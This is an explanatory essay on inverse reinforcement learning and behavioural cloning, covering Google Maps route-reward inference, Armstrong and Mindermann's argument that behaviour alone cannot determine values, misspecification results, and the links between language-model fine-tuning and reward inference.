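In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues at Google (2023) inferred a reward for choosing routes on a road network with 200 million states. They describe this as the largest published test of reward inference on human behaviour. Each state is a segment of road and each action is a turn. The features include predicted travel time, distance, road surface, speed limit and road type, and the demonstrations are trips people took using the app's navigation.

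Google's researchers prefer a reward to a policy because a reward table needs fewer entries. The right turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going, so a table of turning probabilities needs a separate set of entries for every destination. With S states and A actions, it grows in proportion to S²A. A reward table needs only SA entries, because a new destination changes where the trip ends but not the reward for each road. On Google's road network, this makes the reward table smaller by a factor of 200 million. Google can also compute the rewards once, store them, and answer each request with a fast search for the best route, whereas a learned policy would have to run again at every step of every request.

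Soft-optimal planning over so many roads takes a lot of computation, so Barnes and colleagues use it only for the first several turns from the demonstrated path and assume that the driver then takes the best remaining route. They also split the world into regions with separate rewards and merge road segments where the driver has no choice of turn.

The resulting model matched the driver's whole route on 49.6% of trips worldwide, compared with 42.8% for a baseline that used travel time and hand-designed penalties. Barnes and colleagues report relative gains of 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers. A measure of overlap between predicted and actual driving routes improved less, from 0.69 to 0.72.

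Their main results compare different kinds of inferred reward with hand-designed costs, and include no cloned policy. They are good evidence that inferring a reward works better than writing one by hand, but the case against cloning depends on the argument about size and speed. Tran and colleagues raise another problem, which is that a platform helped select the routes in the data. A driver who follows the app's suggestion may be showing trust in the app more than a preference for certain roads.

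A study by Zhao and Liang used Shanghai taxi traces to predict routes to destinations left out of the training data. The result supports transfer to new destinations in the same city, but it doesn't show transfer to a new city or to a network with new tolls.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

An objective also gives a machine a way to improve on the person it learned from. Osa and colleagues describe how AlphaGo started from a neural network trained on human games and could go on to beat a human master because the rules of Go define winning. Most everyday tasks have no such rule, so the objective has to come from elsewhere, and a reward inferred from behaviour is one candidate.

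Matching feature counts guarantees only the demonstrator's own level of reward. To do better, the machine has to maximise the reward given by the inferred weights. For the walker, the park is worth more than the street on 2-minute mornings and less on 5-minute mornings, so a machine that maximised the reward would take the park on every 2-minute morning and never on a 5-minute one. The machine does better than the walker if the walker's departures from this rule were slips, but if some of them were visits to a relative, it has eliminated those visits.

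Researchers can reduce this risk by labelling the data. Tran and colleagues cover methods that combine trusted demonstrations with poor, unlabelled and explicitly bad ones, and weight each kind differently. They insist that "bad" has to refer to a stated objective or constraint, because a vague score for expertise would not settle what counts as a mistake.

### Judging whether people are better off

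Transport planners use welfare analysis to estimate how much worse off a toll or a closed road would leave the people who use the road. Tran and colleagues say nobody should use a behavioural clone for this, because a clone does not recover a reward. It can predict how often people take a route, but not the rate at which they would trade the route for time or money.

The walker's weights do provide such a rate. Economists usually attribute the randomness in a person's choices to passing changes in taste that the analyst can't see. On that view, the value of having both routes open is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of their rewards. Closing the park would lower this value by ln 5 on a 2-minute morning, equivalent to 2.7 minutes of extra walking, and by ln(5/3) on a 5-minute morning, equivalent to about 0.9 minutes.

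If the randomness instead consists of mistakes, the closure reduces the walker's expected reward on a 2-minute morning by 0.8 × ln 4, equivalent to about 1.9 minutes. On 5-minute mornings it leaves the walker about 0.3 minutes better off, because it prevents a mistake that the walker otherwise makes 40% of the time. Both calculations use the same record and weights, but only this one shows a benefit from the closure on 5-minute mornings. The welfare estimate therefore depends on an assumption about what the randomness is, which is part of the wider problem of modelling people's rationality.

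The two motives are in tension because improving on the demonstrator means treating departures from the best action as errors, while the economists' calculation treats them as preferences. Someone who wants both has to decide which departures are errors and which are preferences, and can't do so from feature counts.

Tran and colleagues don't claim that inferring a reward is enough to judge welfare. The analyst also has to fix the scale of the reward, know which options people had, and rule out hidden causes that affect both the options and the choices. In one of their examples, a model infers that someone likes staying at home when the person is there to look after a child.

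### When a simple reward is simply wrong

That example points to the main objection to succinctness. A class with few rewards is quick to search, but it may be small because it leaves out most of what people care about. The learner then converges on the wrong answer, and the d/n guarantee only ensures that it does so with few demonstrations. Google's data suggest that this objection is justified. In a smaller set of cities, a reward linear in the features matched 45.5% of driving routes, while a combination of a neural network and a sparse linear part matched 50.3%.

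Defenders have a good answer to the complaint that people are erratic. If the person's true reward lies in the class but no soft-optimal planner would act on it as the person does, the learned policy will never behave like the person. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that it can still earn nearly as much of the true reward as the person does, because this requires only that the feature counts match. The shortfall shrinks as 1/√*n*, more slowly than *d*/*n*, provided the entropy bonus also shrinks. This result doesn't help when the reward lacks a feature that matters, such as the child at home.

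The other reply is to let the reward be less simple. Tran and colleagues propose a hybrid,

r = β · x + g(z)

in which x holds the attributes a planner needs to interpret, such as time and cost, with restrictions on the signs or sizes of their weights. The function g is a neural network that picks up whatever else affects the choice. The first part can still yield a value of time, under the conditions above, while the second improves the fit.

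However, a flexible g may also absorb the effect of time and cost, leaving β with little meaning. Tran and colleagues suggest adding penalties that keep the two parts from overlapping, or fitting them in stages. They also recommend keeping known prohibitions out of the reward, so that the model treats a closed road as unavailable rather than as a road people dislike. These measures help with recorded constraints. A parent's unrecorded childcare would still end up in g as a taste for staying in, and the better fit would make the mistake harder to notice.

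## The case that behaviour alone does not determine values

A fuller record would include the child and correct the mistake about the parent. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the fullest possible record, where an observer already knows a person's entire policy and would learn nothing more by watching them. They prove that even this observer can't work out what the person wants.

A policy π is the output of a planner *p* applied to a reward *R*, so any pair with p(R) = π fits the person's behaviour. A planner that ignores its reward and always returns the walker's actual policy therefore fits when paired with any reward, such as one point for every trip that avoids the park. Such a planner exists for every policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward.

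Researchers already knew that different rewards can lead to the same optimal behaviour. Watching an optimal agent in enough different environments removes the ambiguity that matters. This method doesn't help when the agent's rationality is unknown, because a planner that ignores the reward fits the agent's behaviour just as well in every environment.

### The cost of acting on the wrong reward

A machine that has to act for someone without knowing their reward can try to limit the damage. Its regret is the value of the best policy under the person's true reward minus the value of the policy it follows. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues:

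max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

In words: whatever policy π the machine follows, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half the worst regret possible.

A choice between two routes shows where the half comes from. Suppose each route is worth between −1 and 1. The worst possible regret is 2, when the machine takes a route worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If it always takes the park, its regret could be 2, because the park may be the route worth −1. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1, half the maximum, whichever of the two routes is worth 1. Any other odds give an expected regret above 1 in one of those two cases.

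The bound concerns the worst case over all rewards that fit the policy, most of which are absurd as descriptions of a person. Anyone who could rule out the absurd ones would do much better than the bound, but they would need information beyond the policy, since all of these rewards fit it.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, doesn't solve the problem. They construct three pairs that fit any policy but are useless as accounts of what a person wants. For the walker, the pairs are:

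- An indifferent planner, which returns the walker's policy whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere. On this account the walker wants nothing.
- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the walker does in each situation and 0 for anything else. The walker wants exactly what the walker does, and never makes a mistake.
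- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the walker does and 0 for anything else. The walker hates every choice and makes it anyway.

To compare these with more sensible accounts, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces any fitting pair can produce the policy with one more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward. A program that produces the policy can produce each degenerate pair with a few more lines. In outline,

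K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b

where *a* and *b* are the lengths of those additions. So a degenerate pair is at most *a* + *b* longer than any pair that fits, including the shortest one and including the true one.

A similar construction works on the true pair of planner *p* and reward *R*. Let *−p* be the planner that treats any reward as *p* would treat its negative. Then *−p* applied to *−R* gives the same policy as *p* applied to *R*, and the descriptions of the two pairs differ in length only by two negations. A preference for simpler explanations therefore can't clearly distinguish a person who pursues something competently from one who wants the opposite and fails at every step.

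Other measures of simplicity don't remove the difficulty. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, since it takes about as long to run as the policy. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which excludes all three degenerate pairs. But this still allows mixtures, such as a walker who is indifferent on 2-minute mornings and greedy on 5-minute ones.

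The choice of programming language matters too. A language could be designed so that the true pair is the single symbol "0" and every other pair is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that *a*, *b* and the double negation be short, as they are in ordinary languages, though they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Such a specially designed language wouldn't help much in practice, because its designer would already need to know the true pair.

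The argument so far shows that bad explanations are nearly as short as the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any decomposition people would accept is longer than the degenerate ones, but they support this only with qualitative arguments. A reasonable decomposition has to specify how strong each bias is in every situation, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements that vary. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a choice problem was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

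These arguments show that a reasonable pair is complicated, but the conjecture needs more than that. The policy is complicated as well, and the shortest program for it might work by running the person's actual planner on the person's actual reward. Each degenerate pair would then contain that program and be slightly longer, so a strict search for the shortest pair would find the reasonable one first. But the reasonable pair would be only a few lines shorter, and a different choice of programming language could reverse the order. Physicists can ignore a needless double negation in a law because the predictions stay the same, but a machine that takes the reward from a pair and maximises it would do the opposite of what it should if the pair contained one.

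### Whether values contain more information than behaviour

Armstrong later restated the argument in terms of information, claiming in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's behaviour, or even their whole policy. Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, illustrates this with a buyer at an auction where bidders do best by bidding what the goods are worth to them.

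The buyer values one kind of chocolate at €40 and the other at €30. Before each sale the announcer mentions either 60 or 0, then calls milk chocolate "sweet" or dark chocolate "sour". The buyer bids €50 for milk after hearing 60 and €30 after hearing 0. For dark chocolate the bids are €40 and €20. The obvious explanation is that the buyer prefers milk and has an anchoring bias, a tendency to drift towards any number just mentioned. Armstrong lists six explanations that give exactly these bids:

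| Preferred chocolate | Biases | Other things the buyer enjoys |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | Anchoring | Nothing |
| Milk | None | Naming a price near the number just heard |
| Dark | Anchoring, and being swayed by "sweet" and "sour" | Nothing |
| Dark | Being swayed by "sweet" and "sour" | Naming a price near the number just heard |
| Dark | Anchoring | Chocolate with a pleasant description |
| Dark | None | Both of these |

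In four of the six explanations, the buyer prefers dark chocolate despite bidding more for milk. Choosing among six equally plausible explanations takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information, and the bids provide none of this information.

Armstrong argues that further experiments can't settle whether the buyer has an anchoring bias or enjoys naming prices near the announcer's number, because any result can be explained by supposing that the buyer enjoys something else too. For example, an experiment might let the buyer choose the number. A buyer who enjoys naming nearby prices should choose 0, to get the chocolate cheaply, while a buyer who knows about the anchoring bias should choose the chocolate's real value, to cancel the bias. But a further enjoyment could explain either choice. If that explanation looks contrived, Armstrong says, it's because we assume that people want money, are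 fairly good at getting it, and regard the announcer's number as irrelevant. These assumptions are true of people, but a machine wouldn't get them from the bids.

An unnamed commenter on the original post doubted the claim about information. The commenter wrote that behaviour contains a great deal of information, and that describing someone as an agent simplifies it by dropping much of it as irrelevant. Someone replied that "people are always fully rational and always do what they want" explains all human behaviour and is simpler than any explanation that includes biases.

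That answer repeats the argument about simplicity without quite addressing the objection. Armstrong and the commenter are both right, but about different things. Armstrong means an exact decomposition, in which a planner and reward together reproduce the entire policy. Such a pair must contain at least as much information as the policy, since the pair is enough to compute the policy. The commenter means the kind of approximate agent model that researchers fit in practice, which contains much less information.

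Suppose the walker takes the street every fifth working day and we know that the park was open, so the reason is either habit or a visit to a relative. The two-weight reward model leaves out this pattern. An exact pair must include it and also specify which reason is right. If the two reasons are equally likely, specifying the right one takes one more bit of information, which neither a perfect clone nor observing any number of further mornings would provide.

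The extra information needn't be large. One answer from the walker would settle this case if we can assume that the walker knows the reason and gives it honestly. The exact result does not establish whether the information that approximate models drop matters for preferences.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers avoid the impossibility result by choosing a planner before they start, which works if they choose correctly. Skalse and Abate note that if a person is soft-optimal, the inferred reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, given the full policy and the right settings. But they cite a study that found detectable differences between human data and data generated by the standard planners.

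In 2017, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans described several ways that inferring values from behaviour can go wrong. One concerns what counts as an action. If a pilot hits an attacker by reflex, labelling the blow as a choice assumes that it shows what the pilot values. Another concerns what people know. A model that assumes people have full information treats a choice made in ignorance, or after forgetting something as short as a password, as evidence of preference.

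Steinhardt and Evans's most detailed example concerns planning. Someone has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. A fully rational person would do it on the first day or never, because waiting has a small downside and no benefit. Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to this behaviour. The first assumed optimal choice with random slips, and after six days of waiting it assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. The second allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give the present too much weight, and it never assigned a high probability to that conclusion.

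A model can predict a person's behaviour accurately and still be wrong about their values. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict every day, but small mistakes about how the person plans could bring its accuracy below 99%. A researcher who judged by accuracy would then choose the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans also imagine a smoker who would carry on even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking may be false even though it predicts well in many situations, including hypothetical ones.

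Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which mistakes about the planner are harmless. Let *f* be the planner the researcher assumes, *g* the person's real planner and R* the true reward. With unlimited data, the researcher arrives at some reward R_h for which

f(R_h) = g(R*)

Given the wrong reward, the assumed planner reproduces the person's behaviour exactly, so its predictions do not reveal the error. Skalse and Abate treat the inferred reward as correct if it ranks policies in the same order as the true one. Suppose that assuming planner *f* leads to a correct reward whenever the person does plan according to *f*. They prove that assuming *f* when the person actually uses *g* is then harmless only if *g* is equivalent to changing the reward in a way that preserves the ranking and then applying *f*.

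The walker provides an example of each kind. Misjudging how erratic the walker is does no harm, because it rescales all the weights and leaves the ranking unchanged. But suppose the walker always overestimates the extra minutes by half. The true penalty per minute is then about 0.398, lower than the inferred 0.597, and the true point of indifference is about 6.5 extra minutes, not the model's 4.3. An assistant that maximised the inferred reward would send the walker down the street on mornings when the park takes 5 extra minutes, even though the walker would be better off in the park.

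Because a pass-or-fail test of rewards doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones, Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0 for rewards that rank policies identically. The scale ignores the overall size of a reward, since doubling every number doesn't change how it ranks policies. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification of the planner, including mistakes about settings such as the discount rate, can lead to very large errors in the reward.

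This can happen when someone chooses two options almost equally often. Someone who takes the park on 51% of mornings appears to like it slightly more than the street, and someone who takes it on 49% appears to like it slightly less. Their behaviour differs on two mornings in a hundred, but their inferred rewards point in opposite directions and are as far apart as the scale allows. The error may matter even though the choices are nearly even, because the record doesn't show whether these people care little about the route or care a lot but choose erratically.

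These results are worst-case guarantees and don't show how often the worst case occurs with typical people. Prior knowledge about the reward can also help, since the framework lets researchers exclude some rewards in advance. Someone who only wants to imitate behaviour in the same situations can ignore errors in the inferred reward, since the wrong reward still produces the right behaviour there.

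### Where the missing information could come from

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from observation alone. *Three anchorings* illustrates this with three sales of chocolates in which changing one detail changes the price. When the detail is a number the buyer has just heard, the author regards the effect as clearly a bias. When it is the taste of the chocolate, nearly everyone would call the effect a preference, and a case in between is open to debate. The prices follow the same pattern each time, so the different verdicts come from the people judging.

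*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a machine is given a few of these assumptions and finds the rest itself. A handful of labelled examples, such as "this is a bias", teaches it roughly what the categories mean. It could then read psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias as evidence about people's minds. Without the examples, it might treat everything people write as more behaviour to predict, much as a listener might treat a dishonest politician's speech.

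In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, the categories are too tangled for a few examples to separate. Anchoring looks more like a taste than racial bias or hindsight bias does, and moral ideas of purity seem to reuse some of the brain's machinery for disgust. The machine would classify correctly near its examples and make large mistakes elsewhere. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the categories would be poorly defined. Armstrong doesn't say which scenario is more likely. Anyone who takes this approach has accepted the impossibility result and is betting that the missing assumptions are few and that people agree on them.

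Other researchers try to learn the biases along with the reward. Evans and colleagues used Bayesian inference to estimate both a person's preferences and particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. Another approach starts with a flexible planner that is close to soft-optimal and adjusts it to fit behaviour. These methods can correct many of the errors that Steinhardt and Evans describe, but each relies on an assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour. Evans and colleagues chose which biases to look for, and the other approach requires the planner to stay close to rational.

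Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggested using what people approve of as a second source of data. Someone may give in to a temptation and disapprove of having done so. If their preferences are the same when they act and when they judge, any difference between what they do and what they approve of must come from bias. Martin said this would reduce the number of labels needed, but some would still be necessary. It also relies on preferences being the same in both settings, which is itself a normative assumption.

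Evidence about how a person thinks goes furthest beyond behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, whose full house loses only if her opponent Bob holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and call because his confidence suggests he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same call. If we could read Alice's thinking as a program, we could check whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is high, or from Bob's manner and calls when it is low.

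Looking inside the program would settle the matter only if we knew what its parts stood for. In the example, we know this from their names. A brain has no such labels, so somebody would have to work out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that examining the mechanism can reveal preferences that the policy does not determine, but they still need an assumption that links the mechanism to what it represents.

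A commenter called Veedrac thought this concession should go further. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong answers Veedrac's complaint that results about mathematical functions don't carry over to physical people. Veedrac held that liking something is a real mental state, and that we know some mental states are good and others bad. On this view, a reward function only puts numbers on such states, as a thermometer's scale puts numbers on heat. Numbering the scale backwards wouldn't make it a matter of opinion which of two objects is hotter.

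Armstrong replied that preferences are an interpretation that people place on one another through an evolved instinct. He said an outside observer without that instinct would not find any particular set of preferences in people. Veedrac asked whether this would still be true of an observer who fully understood conscious experience. If such an observer could recognise liking and suffering, facts about the mind would determine much about values that behaviour can't. Veedrac had already granted that the numbers in a reward function involve arbitrary choices. Armstrong thought it enough that people have preferences from their own point of view, so long as a machine learns to interpret people as they interpret each other.

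## The case that the two methods are one

In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations, the walker gets a reward for doing whatever it does. For a soft-optimal planner, the logarithms of a clone's action probabilities are a reward of this kind. Some researchers therefore regard cloning and reward inference as one method in two notations.

### A reward for every policy

A soft-optimal planner assigns each action a value Q and each situation a value V:

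Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount rate, and the sum runs over the available actions. Dividing exp Q by the sum of the exponentials, which is exp V(s), gives the planner's probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Taking logarithms and substituting for Q gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

This equation turns any policy into a reward, whatever function we choose for V. The simplest choice is V = 0 everywhere, which leaves r = log π. Q is then also log π, so its exponentials add up to 1, and V, the logarithm of that sum, is 0 as assumed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states as a lemma that, if the reward is unrestricted, the log-probabilities of the cloned policy already solve the maximum-entropy inference problem. The policy only needs full support,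 meaning that every action has a nonzero probability in every situation, because the logarithm of zero is infinite.

On 2-minute mornings, the walker's log-policy reward is −0.22 for the park and −1.61 for the street. The two-weight model gave rewards of 1.39 and 0. The park's reward is 1.39 higher in both cases, and adding V = 1.61 to each log-probability gives the two-weight model's rewards.

The freedom to choose V is known as potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. Assign a number c(s) to every state, and add c(s) − γE[c(s′)] to the reward for each action. Over a whole route, the additions come to

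c(s₀) − γc(s₁) + γc(s₁) − γ²c(s₂) + … = c(s₀)

All the numbers cancel except the one for the starting point, which is the same for every route. Suppose the path through the park passes a kiosk, and c is 3 at the kiosk and 0 elsewhere. Without discounting, the walker loses 3 points on reaching the kiosk and gets them back on leaving. Nobody could tell from the walker's routes whether these points exist.

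### Where compression comes from

The log-policy reward has one number for each action in each situation, as many as the clone has. It also keeps every habit and slip. If the walker almost always takes the street on every fifth working day, the reward strongly favours the street on those days. Inferring a reward from an unrestricted class therefore compresses nothing, and it gives no more guidance about an 8-minute detour than the table did.

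A reward function can be more compact than a policy only if the modeller restricts which reward functions are allowed. Two weights cover every length of detour because the modeller has decided that each extra minute lowers the reward by the same amount. Google's reward table was small because its researchers required the same reward for every destination. If they had let the reward vary freely with the destination, the table would have needed as many entries as the policy.

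Ng and Russell's claim that a reward is the most succinct definition of a task can't be true of rewards in general. It is true of a particular person if some small class of rewards reproduces what that person does. Similarly, some behaviour is left unexplained only if the class of rewards is restricted, since an unrestricted reward can account for everything a person does by treating all of it as wanted.

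### Matching the demonstrator

If a policy and a reward are interchangeable, an imitator may not need the reward at all. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon showed in 2016 that inferring a reward by maximum causal entropy and then planning for it gives the same policy as solving a single problem:

minimise over π: ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_demo) − H(π)

Here ρ_π(s, a) is how often the learner meets situation *s* and takes action *a*, ρ_demo is the same frequency for the demonstrator, and H is the entropy of the policy. The function ψ* measures the mismatch between the two sets of frequencies. The reward no longer appears in the problem, though the form of ψ* depends on how the researcher penalises rewards during inference. With no penalty, ψ* is infinite for any mismatch, so the frequencies have to agree exactly.

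*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) expresses behavioural cloning and two popular forms of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as ways of minimising a divergence between the demonstrator's behaviour and the learner's. In the table, KL(P ‖ Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P.

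| Method | What it minimises | What it penalises most |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | KL(demonstrator's actions ‖ learner's actions), in situations the demonstrator met | Giving little probability to something the demonstrator does |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) | KL(learner's situations and actions ‖ demonstrator's) | Doing something the demonstrator hardly ever does |
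| Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) | Jensen–Shannon divergence between the same two distributions | Both kinds of mismatch, but never without limit |

GAIL and AIRL both train a second network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and use its output as the learner's reward. Like behavioural cloning, each minimises a divergence, which is a measure of how much the learner's behaviour differs from the demonstrator's. All three divergences are zero when the learner behaves exactly like the demonstrator, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough learner the methods end at the same policy. They can end at different policies when the learner can't match the demonstrator perfectly.

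Suppose the path through the park forks around a flower bed. The walker goes left on 49.5% of mornings, right on 49.5%, and straight across the flowers on 1%. An imitator must choose between policy A, which takes each way a third of the time, and policy B, which goes left on 98% of mornings and takes each of the other ways on 1%. Cloning's divergence is 0.51 bits for A and 2.30 for B, so cloning chooses A and the imitator crosses the flowers on a third of mornings. With the order of the distributions reversed, as in AIRL, the divergence is 1.31 bits for A and 0.91 for B, so the imitator chooses B and rarely goes right, though the walker does so on about half of mornings.

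Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, found that cloning and GAIL often blend alternatives in this way, and argued for the reversed divergence. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes that the blended behaviour can be dangerous, which is a common reason for preferring the reversed divergence. But the reversed divergence has a drawback for what each method keeps, because it can drop whole patterns of behaviour without much penalty.

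Cloning also differs from the other two methods because it ignores the situations the learner's actions lead to. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested which difference matters more by building a variant of AIRL that measures divergence in the same direction as cloning but still matches situations as well as actions. They trained all the methods on 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations from four simulated walking and running robots. With 4 demonstrations from the four-legged robot, the clone scored 82, AIRL 6,024 and the variant 6,607. The variant did about as well as AIRL throughout, so the direction of the divergence can't explain the clone's failure. The researchers attribute the gap to the matching of situations.

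Ghasemipour and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show whether direction matters when a demonstrator has several ways of doing something. The clones also seem to have learned little from extra data. On one robot, their score fell from 1,804 with 4 demonstrations to 726 with 32. Matching situations also requires practice in the environment, which the clones never had. The gain therefore comes from information about the dynamics and isn't evidence about whether the demonstrator had a goal.

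### Fine-tuning as reward inference

Text generation is an especially simple environment. The state is everything written so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the dynamics just append that token to the text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a language model to predict the tokens of example answers, which is behavioural cloning.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, connected this training to inverse soft-Q learning, a method that searches for action values and derives a reward from them. The Google DeepMind team rewrote its objective as the average over the demonstrations of

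λ (V(s) + log π(a | s) − γV(s′))² − log π(a | s)

which training makes as small as possible. The last term is the cloning objective. The expression in brackets is, up to scale, the reward from the identity above, so the first term penalises large rewards. Setting λ to zero gives plain cloning, and raising it restricts the reward more and more.

Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 language models to summarise news articles and solve school mathematics problems. The models trained with the penalty did slightly better than cloning, most clearly in mathematics, and kept more variety in their answers. The penalty is the only difference between this objective and cloning, so the gains are evidence that it restricts the reward in a useful way.

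Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that without the penalty the two objectives are identical. For one demonstration, the reduced form of inverse soft-Q learning maximises

Σ [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1})] − V(s₀)

Replacing Q(s_t, a_t) with log π(a_t | s_t) + V(s_t) turns this into

Σ log π(a_t | s_t) + Σ [V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1})] − V(s₀)

The middle sum collapses to V(s₀) because the value at the end of the text is zero. This cancels the last term and leaves the log-probability of the demonstration, which supervised fine-tuning maximises. The proof assumes no discounting, that each token leads to exactly one next state, and that nothing further restricts the reward. Given that last assumption, the result nearly restates the log-policy identity.

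Li, Vu and colleagues then use the fine-tuned model to provide a reward for every token. They don't use log π alone, because log-probabilities are never positive, so every extra token costs something and the shortest answers win. Instead they subtract the log-probability from a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

reward = log π_final(a | s) − log π_halfway(a | s)

A token gets a high reward if the second half of training made it more likely. In one example, a multiplier in a correct calculation of overtime pay was changed from 1.2 to 2.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward.

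They fine-tuned four pretrained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 example answers, some written by other language models, and then trained the four models further on this reward. GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose the answers given after the further training over those given before it in 55% to 67% of comparisons, depending on the model and benchmark.

The equivalence supplies log π alone as the reward, and this reward didn't help. The figures were 40% to 51%, with only one of the twelve above 50%. A soft-optimal planner with log π as its reward reproduces the clone, and a planner that maximises log π without the entropy bonus favours whatever is most probable. The improvement depended on comparing two stages of training, which adds information that the finished clone doesn't contain.

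### A reward model inside every language model

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make a broader claim: any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward model. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible token before converting the scores to probabilities. Li, Xu and colleagues treat the logits as soft-optimal action values and derive a reward for each token from the identity. For a complete response, the values cancel along the way and leave

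total reward = α log π(response | prompt) + V(prompt)

where α sets the scale. The second term is the same for every response to a prompt, so the reward ranks responses by how probable the model finds them.

The rewards for single tokens are less meaningful than their total. Adding the same number to all the logits in one state leaves every probability unchanged, so training on next-token prediction doesn't determine that number. But the number changes V, and with it the reward for each token, which is the same freedom that shaping allows. Li, Xu and colleagues accept that even complete knowledge of the demonstrator's policy wouldn't identify the true reward, and they limit their guarantee to comparisons between two responses to the same prompt.

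The guarantee assumes that the demonstrator is soft-optimal for the true reward. Under that assumption, the inferred probability of preferring one response to another differs from the true probability by at most αHε/2, where H is the length of the response in tokens and ε is the model's largest error in the log-probability of any token. For 500 tokens, an error of 0.01 and α = 1, the bound is 2.5, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

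The assumption about the demonstrator is harder to accept for pretraining, where the demonstrations are text from the web. If many people repeat a mistake and few correct it, the mistake is more probable than the correction and gets a higher reward. *LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this reward but criticises it for measuring likelihood rather than the soundness of reasoning.

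Changing the prompt can help. One existing method is to show the model a question and an answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This draws on what the model has learned about how people judge answers, which may differ from the answers people usually give. Li, Xu and colleagues treat this method as a special case of their own. They also report that their reward outperforms other ways of using a language model as a judge, and can outperform reward models trained on human comparisons.

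*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well rewards based on probabilities generalise. It compared two kinds of reward model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. An implicit model scores a response by the scaled log-ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original language model. An explicit model adds a small linear layer that computes a score from the network's internal representation of the response. Both started from the same language models and used the same data and loss function.

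Razin and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four preferred responses that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed. Both the explicit and the implicit models learned to rank these responses perfectly, including on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the implicit models had learned to prefer the paraphrased responses that disagreed.

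This happens because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making "Yes" more likely leaves less for "Sure". Training an implicit model to reward one phrase can therefore reduce its reward for another that could fill the same place in a sentence. The two phrases don't compete in an explicit model. If its internal representations of them are similar, raising the score of one also raises the score of the other. Razin and colleagues prove this for a simplified case with one-token responses and fixed representations, where the implicit model never does better than guessing on tokens missing from its training data.

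They also ruled out the explanation that implicit models do badly because they have to learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds of model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit models recognised 99.3% of new cases and the explicit ones 98.0%, even though the implicit models could not produce a single correct cycle.

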